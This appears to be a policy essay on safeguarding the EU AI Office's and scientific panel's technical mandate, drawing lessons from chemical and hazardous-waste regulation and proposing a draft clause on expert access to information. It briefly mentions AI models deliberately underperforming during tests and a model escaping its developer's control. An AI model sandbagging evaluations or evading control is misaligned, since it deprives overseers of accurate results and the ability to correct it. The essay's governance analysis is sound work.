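The dispute over protective equipment has a close counterpart in AI testing. Companies add safeguards to their models, such as training them to refuse dangerous requests and filtering their answers. An evaluator who assumes these safeguards work will find less danger than one who tests the model without them. The EU's July 2026 regulation on evaluations does not expressly grant access to versions without safeguards, so the AI Office will decide much of this case by case. As with respirators, evaluators could report both results. The result without safeguards matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.

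The default test for endocrine disruptors and the AI Act's compute threshold both stand in for a property that is hard to measure directly, and both become more influential the longer officials take to write better criteria. Sweden could sue over the endocrine disruptor criteria because legislators had set a deadline, but a government seeking the AI Act's systemic-risk criteria would have no deadline to rely on.

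The judgments on lead chromates and titanium dioxide would probably affect an AI Office decision that relied on the scientific panel. If the Office ordered a company to withdraw a model because of a qualified alert, the company could argue that the Office had not examined the alert critically or that the experts had overlooked a relevant factor. The company's lawyers would surely add that most of the members who voted for the alert may not have seen the documents behind it. The Office would be safer if it ran its own tests before acting and kept a thorough record of them.

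Other features of chemical regulation fit AI badly. Toxicologists have internationally agreed test guidelines, and a substance stays the same, so a rat study from the 1990s could still be the central evidence in 2017. Developers replace or update AI models within months, and there are hardly any agreed tests for the most serious risks. An AI model may also underperform on purpose when it is being tested, which a chemical cannot do.

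Delay matters even more. Nine years passed between the French proposal on titanium dioxide and the final judgment, and the pigment was still on sale when the court ruled. If a court took even three years to rule on an AI model, the developer would probably have retired the model by then. The judgment could still guide later evaluations, but the company and the public would have lived with whatever applied in the meantime.

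## Which safeguards keep a technical mandate intact

Legislators cannot know when an agency will finish its rules or when a court will issue its judgment, but they can decide what applies in the meantime. They can also specify some features of a technical body that later rules cannot change. All these safeguards have drawbacks, usually reduced flexibility or extra work for staff, and several have been used long enough to evaluate.

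### Limits in the main law

A power in the main law is safer than one in a secondary rule because only the legislature can remove it, so the AI Office's right to inspect the makers of AI systems is better protected than its access to model weights. Explicit wording has mattered more in the United States since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Agencies can now more easily lose powers that depend on a generous reading.

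American hazardous waste law shows what this safeguard costs. In 1976 Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA) and gave EPA 18 months to write the main rules. EPA missed the deadline and issued them between 1980 and 1982 under a court order. By 1984 Congress had lost patience, and it wrote much of the detail into amendments itself. Many of the amendments' provisions are nearly indistinguishable from the regulations they tell EPA to issue, according to *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*. Porter (1986), the EPA official in charge of the programme, estimated that the amended version would cost companies $20 billion a year by the 1990s, compared with $1 billion to $3 billion for the old one.

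One provision of RCRA, the US waste law, gave the owners of ponds holding liquid waste four years to install double liners and a system for collecting leaks. Hill's *An Overview of RCRA* (1991), written by an EPA lawyer, reports that this forced more than 90% of the existing ponds to close. Congress may have been content with that, since such ponds leak into groundwater. But engineering requirements written into law have to stay right for decades, and nobody could be that confident about a method for testing AI models.

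Legislators can instead fix the level of protection and let officials choose the means. They did this in Article 2(13) of the AI Act, the new power to relax duties for products with their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. From August 2028 those containing high-risk AI would otherwise have to meet both sets of rules. The Commission can limit the AI Act's duties by delegated act on two conditions:

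- The product's own law must protect health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well as the AI Act duty in question.
- The change must not reduce the overall level of protection under the AI Act.

Suppose the Commission wants to relax the duties on software that reads X-rays. It could drop the AI Act's risk-management duty if the law on medical devices demanded an equally thorough process. Excellent radiation rules in that law would not justify dropping the checks on training data, because the comparison is made for each particular duty. The condition on overall protection covers cases where each exemption looks harmless but several together leave a gap. The word "or" in the first condition is a weak point, because a company could argue that better protection of safety makes up for weaker protection against discrimination. A court might have to settle the matter.

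The clause also sets a default that requires companies to meet all the AI Act's duties if the Commission adopts nothing. Delay therefore does not reduce protection, and the industry has a reason to want the Commission to act on time. Legislators included no such default for machinery.

The official text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for the delegated acts under Article 2(13). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, instead gives 2 August 2028, the date by which the new AI requirements for machinery must apply. It also says the mechanism works through implementing acts, which would leave Parliament without a veto. Under the 2027 deadline, an act would be in force by early February 2028, six months before the duties begin, even if the Commission adopted it on the last day and Parliament examined it for six months.

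Nobody has tested Article 2(13) yet, but similar conditions have worked elsewhere. Parliament vetoed the first rules on information for savers because they broke the main law's requirement that the information not mislead. The EU courts annulled the lead chromates authorisation because the Commission had not met the condition on alternatives. The main drawback is that levels of protection have no common unit, so lawyers can dispute any comparison. Legislators could add a similar sentence to Article 68 of the AI Act, barring any condition on the scientific panel's alerts that is stricter than necessary to prevent frivolous ones. Had the Act included this from the start, the Commission would have had to justify the qualified majority in its first draft.

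### Deadlines, alone and with a default rule

Agencies often miss deadlines that carry no consequences. American agencies missed more than 1,400 of the deadlines Congress set between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total, according to *Compelling Compliance* (2024). Bertelli and Doherty (2019) report in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda* that agencies never issue some required rules.

Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, found that deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. They also found that agencies under a deadline are more likely to use interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented, and that many courts excuse them for skipping the usual steps. Deadlines also draw staff away from work that has none. For a technical body, a rushed rule without consultation may be worse than a late one.

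The 1984 waste law attached consequences, which lawyers called hammers, to many of its deadlines. It banned companies from burying hazardous waste after set dates unless they had first treated it to an EPA standard. If EPA set no standard for a waste, companies had almost no lawful way to bury it, so chemical companies that might otherwise have welcomed delay needed EPA to finish the standards.

Congress did not attach the same consequence to every group of wastes, so the law allows a rough comparison.

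| Wastes | EPA's deadline | Default if EPA set no standard | What EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | Ban | Issued standards a day early |
| Liquids with metals or cyanides | 8 July 1987 | Ban above concentrations fixed in the law | Set no standards, and the ban took effect |
| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Burial only in lined sites, if no treatment was practical | Set standards for some |
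| All remaining wastes known in 1984 | 8 May 1990 | Ban | Issued standards on time |
| Wastes listed after 1984 | Six months after listing | None | Missed the deadlines |

Hill slightly overstates the hammers' effect in crediting them with getting all of EPA's treatment standards out on time. EPA's *Land Disposal Restrictions for First Third Scheduled Wastes* (1988) left some wastes without standards while only the milder default applied. The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the wastes with no default, and EPA agreed to a court-approved schedule. EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program* records four more sets of rules between 1991 and 1998, issued partly to keep to that schedule.

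The same agency met its deadlines when missing them would have stopped factories from disposing of waste, did part of the work when the default was mild, and fell years behind when there was no default. The comparison is imperfect because the wastes with hammers came first, so the others may have waited because staff were busy. EPA could also postpone a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment plants, which made the threat weaker than it looked.

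In the strictness model described earlier, a very harsh default makes a committee accept weak rules to avoid it. Congress reduced this risk by also requiring EPA's standards to make the waste substantially less toxic or less likely to spread. A legislature that writes a harsh default should also set a minimum of this kind. The standards still had flaws, and after a company challenged those from May 1990, a court made EPA take account of other hazardous substances in some wastes. Haste may have contributed to the flaws, though agencies also lose cases over rules they wrote slowly.

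The default can also be the agency's own draft. In 1990 Congress ordered new rules on food labels and provided that the proposed rules would become final if the agency did not finalize them on time. Magill (1995), in *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking*, found that this pushed the agency to settle key issues and strengthened its position against both the food industry and the rest of the executive branch. Such a default helps an agency that wants to act but faces obstruction. It would do little about a reluctant Commission, which could write a weak draft.

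Defaults could also be useful in much smaller matters at the AI Office. If the Office has not decided on an alert within its two weeks, the alert could by law go automatically to the AI Board, with the panel's evidence. This would take almost no effort, and an official who needed more time could prevent the referral by opening an inquiry. The criteria for systemic risk have no deadline, so legislators would have to set one before a default could apply.

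### Publishing drafts and reasons

A duty to explain departures from expert advice can constrain an agency when a court enforces it. The US Clean Air Act requires EPA to explain any important difference between its proposed air-quality standards and the recommendations of an independent scientific committee. In 2006 the committee advised an annual limit on fine particles of 13 to 14 micrograms per cubic metre, but EPA kept its limit at 15. A federal appeals court sent the limit back to EPA in 2009 because the agency had not adequately explained how that limit would protect health. In 2012 EPA adopted a limit of 12.

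EPA won the next such dispute, over ozone. It had again chosen a looser limit than the committee recommended, but in 2013 the same court accepted its explanation, partly because the committee had not made clear how much of its advice was science and how much was policy. For the same reason, the scientific panel's alerts would be harder to dismiss as a difference of opinion if they kept the evidence about a model separate from the panel's view of what to do.

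Publishing drafts is a weaker safeguard on its own. California's privacy agency published every formal draft and still gave up most of the scope of its rules on automated decisions. Publication mainly helps those who can act on the drafts, such as a court or a parliament with a veto. Officials can also adapt by settling difficult matters before the first public draft.

The easiest improvement for the AI Office would be a duty to give reasons when it closes an alert, which it does not have now. This would take a few pages of writing each time. The Commission could also publish each draft implementing act it sends to the AI Committee alongside the version on which the public commented, with the changes marked.

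### Rights for the experts

Duties on officials are of limited use if the experts lack the means to work. The panel already has the most important right, to start work on its own initiative, but its other rights are weaker. Under the rules published by the European Commission, experts must respond to communications from the panel's secretariat and put in the necessary effort on assigned tasks, but nobody has a general duty to respond to the experts.

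The European Systemic Risk Board, a body of central bankers and supervisors that watches for dangers to the whole financial system, shows what a right to warn can achieve. It may issue warnings and recommendations on its own initiative, and whoever receives a recommendation must act on it or explain why not. In 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets. The warnings had evidently not removed the problem by 2019, when the Board took the stronger step of sending formal recommendations to six of the eight. Large institutions also support the Board's members, whereas most of the AI panel's members have university jobs and no staff for this work.

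Two modest changes would narrow that difference. The panel's chair could have a yearly budget of paid days to assign to work that members propose, so that members are no longer paid only for examining the AI Office's questions. A budget of 120 days would allow two per member. The panel could also have two or three analysts who take instructions from the chair. They would equal about 2% of the AI Office's staff, but even that would be a strain while its evaluation unit has only 36 people.

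The 2026 amendments may help a little with pay. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a member state that uses the panel's experts may have to pay them at the Commission's rate. National authorities could therefore become a second source of paid work, although the AI Office still decides which of their requests reach the panel.

### Independence: what an EU agency may decide

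Giving a technical body its own legal identity is a stronger safeguard, but EU law limits how much such a body may decide. This limit, known as the Meroni doctrine, comes from a 1958 Court of Justice ruling. The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two bodies under Belgian private law run a scheme that charged steelmakers to keep the price of scrap stable. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers, whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy, because this would shift responsibility to a body that the treaty did not make responsible.

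In a 2014 ruling on short selling, the Court showed how much room the doctrine leaves. A 2012 regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. The United Kingdom sued to annul ESMA's power (case C-270/12), but the Court upheld it because legislators had limited it closely. ESMA may act only against a cross-border threat to markets or financial stability that national authorities have not dealt with adequately. It must consult the Systemic Risk Board first, and its measures lapse after three months unless renewed.

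An EU agency for AI could probably receive a similar emergency power. The law might let it suspend a model that had escaped its developer's control if the developer had not contained it, with the order lapsing after three months. The agency could perhaps also impose fines, as ESMA does on credit-rating agencies, if legislators fixed the amounts in as much detail as they did for ESMA. A power to decide how much risk from AI is acceptable in general would very likely fail the test. The Commission would have to keep that decision, so the agency would still answer to a political body on the most important questions.

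Research on whether insulating agencies from political control helps is encouraging but limited. The political scientist David Lewis found that, among American agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, those insulated from the president's control lasted longer. He later found that federal programmes under career officials received better grades from the White House budget office than those under political appointees. However, the grades measured management more than results, and politicians may send appointees to the more difficult programmes.

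Fabrizio Gilardi studied why governments in Western Europe make regulators independent, and found that they do so particularly where investors need assurance that the rules will outlast the next election. This does not establish that independent regulators do better work. Martino Maggetti found in 2007 that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Better evidence on performance comes from a 2018 study by Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty, in which competition authorities with more formal independence made better decisions, judging by specialists' ratings.

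An office can survive without keeping its capacity to do its work. The US Office of Financial Research still exists and has its own fee income, but it has lost nearly two-thirds of its staff. Guaranteed funding therefore needs to be paired with guaranteed posts, or at least a duty to publish the number of vacancies. Even then, a government determined to shrink an office can leave its work undone and pay its staff to do something else.

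An advisory body's independence is easiest to undermine through appointments. In 2017 EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its advisory committees, a policy the courts overturned in 2020. A new administration dismissed every member of the clean air committee in 2021, and the next did the same in 2025. Both administrations said they were restoring balance or integrity. The AI panel's present terms all end together, and the Commission can renew them. Longer, staggered, non-renewable terms would protect the panel better, though a weak appointee would also stay longer.

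Strict rules on outside interests can shrink the supply of experts. Uuk notes that the European Food Safety Authority asks its experts to declare interests going back five years and publishes the declarations. He proposed stricter limits for AI testers from August 2028. A tie to any model provider in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert, while an older tie, up to three years back, would count only if it was with the company whose model the expert would test. This seems a sensible compromise, because it lets people with industry experience become inspectors without letting them inspect a recent employer.

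### Who can go to court

Courts are the last safeguard, and access to them in the EU is unequal. Governments, Parliament, the Council and the Commission can challenge any binding EU act within two months. A private party can generally challenge only an act that is addressed to it or that affects it directly and individually. An AI company that receives an order from the AI Office can therefore sue, while a campaign group that thinks the Office is too lenient normally cannot. The scientific panel has no legal personality, so it could not sue either.

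American law gives outsiders more power to challenge late rules than EU law does. A citizens' lawsuit forced EPA to issue its first hazardous-waste rules, and judges can set an agency a new deadline. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which EPA was six years late with a set of rules. The court called the delay "egregious", set new deadlines and refused any further extension. The EU courts can only declare that the Commission has failed to act, so the Commission did not promptly issue criteria for endocrine disruptors after Sweden won its case.

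American lawsuits also have drawbacks. Whoever sues first can end up setting an agency's priorities, and staff working to meet a court's schedule cannot spend that time on other work that may matter more.

Delay is a serious weakness in both systems. The final judgments on lead chromates and titanium dioxide came more than four years and almost six years, respectively, after the Commission's decisions, far longer than most AI models stay in use. Judges can suspend an act in the meantime but seldom do. Legislators could create a faster route by letting the panel's chair take a refusal to the AI Board, which would have a month to publish its opinion. The opinion could not bind the Commission, but it would come while the model was still in use.

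### The case against fixed rules and insulated experts

There are good arguments for leaving mandates open to change. Fixed numbers go out of date, as the AI Act's compute threshold does whenever computing gets cheaper. If legislators had written API access into the Act as the way to test models, testers could not have examined weights. Any safeguard that stops a hostile Commission from weakening a rule may also stop a well-meaning one from fixing it. Amending the Act took eight months when almost everybody wanted a delay, and could take much longer if they disagreed.

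The democratic objection is at least as serious. Whether a model's benefits justify its risks depends on values, and voters have as much claim to judge those as computer scientists do. Experts in a small field also tend to share training, employers and assumptions. Voters can't remove them if they are wrong, and safeguards protect mistaken panels as well as careful ones. The consequences of ECHA's flawed opinion on titanium dioxide were undone only after a lawsuit. A government elected on a promise of lighter AI regulation has a fair claim to deliver it.

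This is a persuasive argument against letting experts make the final decision, but it does much less to justify keeping information from them. A minister who allows a risky model loses no legitimate power when a panel reads the test results and publishes its opinion, and voters can judge the decision better. The strongest safeguards should therefore protect the experts' ability to investigate and report, while decisions about what to do can stay with people whom voters or parliaments can remove.

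Rules going out of date is a smaller problem if the main law sets a fixed purpose and requires officials to review the details regularly. The table applies this to the AI Act.

| Subject | Fix in the main law | Leave to later rules | How to notice that a rule has aged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk models | The most capable models get closer supervision | The compute threshold and other tests | A yearly decision, with reasons, to keep or change the threshold |
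| Alerts | Experts can warn without permission and receive a reasoned answer | The form of an alert, and the votes needed up to a maximum | Yearly figures on alerts and answers |
| Model tests | Access deep enough to answer the question | APIs, weights or methods not yet invented | Testers report what they could not examine |
| Staff | Enough evaluators for the number of models | Numbers, skills and pay | A yearly opinion from the AI Board |

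The yearly decision would let the Commission keep the threshold unchanged if it explained why. This approach has limits, because a purpose such as "enough evaluators" is hard to enforce even when everyone agrees on it. A fixed number is better where officials would have a strong incentive to stretch a vague standard, as with response deadlines.

### A draft clause on access to information

The panel's access to information is a good place to try this approach. The rules for the five-step procedure are inconsistent about who appoints the rapporteur, the member who makes the request. In the text published by the European Commission, a recital assigns the appointment to the chair and the secretariat, Article 7 to the Commission in consultation with the chair, and Article 15 to the secretariat. The following clause could replace this procedure as a new article in the AI Act.

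1. Members of the scientific panel who are working on a task or preparing a qualified alert shall have access to the information they need for that work. This covers information that the Commission holds and information that it can require from a provider.
2. At least one-fifth of the panel's members may request access. They shall name the model, the question they want to answer and the information that would help to answer it. No member may support more than two requests a year.
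3. The Commission shall decide within 14 days. It may ask for clarification once, which extends this period by at most seven days. It may refuse only if the information is irrelevant to the question or if no form of access would keep it secure. It shall give its reasons to the panel and the AI Board.
4. If the Commission does not decide in time, the request counts as approved.
5. Before a vote on an alert, every member who has signed a declaration of confidentiality may read the information on which the alert relies, in a place or system that the Commission has secured.
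6. The Commission may adopt implementing acts on security, technical means and the form of requests. These acts shall not add grounds for refusal, raise the number of members in paragraph 2 or lengthen the periods in paragraph 3.
7. Each year the Commission shall publish the number of requests, the time it took to decide them and the ground for each refusal.

Suppose 12 of the 60 members send a request on 1 March for a company's internal tests of whether its model helps with cyberattacks. The AI Office would have to answer by 15 March, or by 22 March if it asks for clarification. The present rules set no outer limit, because the Office can keep asking for more details.

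The limit on signatures addresses the workload. The panel has 60 members, each can sign two requests a year, and each request needs 12 signatures, so the panel can make at most ten requests a year. The AI Office can plan for that maximum, whereas a test of necessity sets none. Members would also be less likely to sign a request out of curiosity.

The default in paragraph 4 applies only if the Office misses the deadline, in which case the Commission sends the company the request as the members drafted it. Officials can avoid this by refusing the request with reasons before the deadline. The company could still challenge the request in court. The Meroni doctrine should cause little difficulty, because the Commission keeps the power to demand documents and the experts cannot punish anyone.

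Paragraph 5 would have the greatest drawbacks. It lets all 60 members, instead of at most three, read the documents before they vote, which raises the risk of a leak. A reading room from which nobody can take copies would reduce that risk, but members who live elsewhere would have to travel to Brussels unless the Commission built a secure remote system.

Paragraph 6 works like Article 2(13). The Commission could move from a reading room to an encrypted system without amending the Act, but it could not use the change to reduce what the panel can see. The remaining weakness is the security ground in paragraph 3, because the panel could not challenge a refusal in court. A Commission that wanted to keep the panel out could declare every document too sensitive, and the yearly report would then give the same ground for every refusal.
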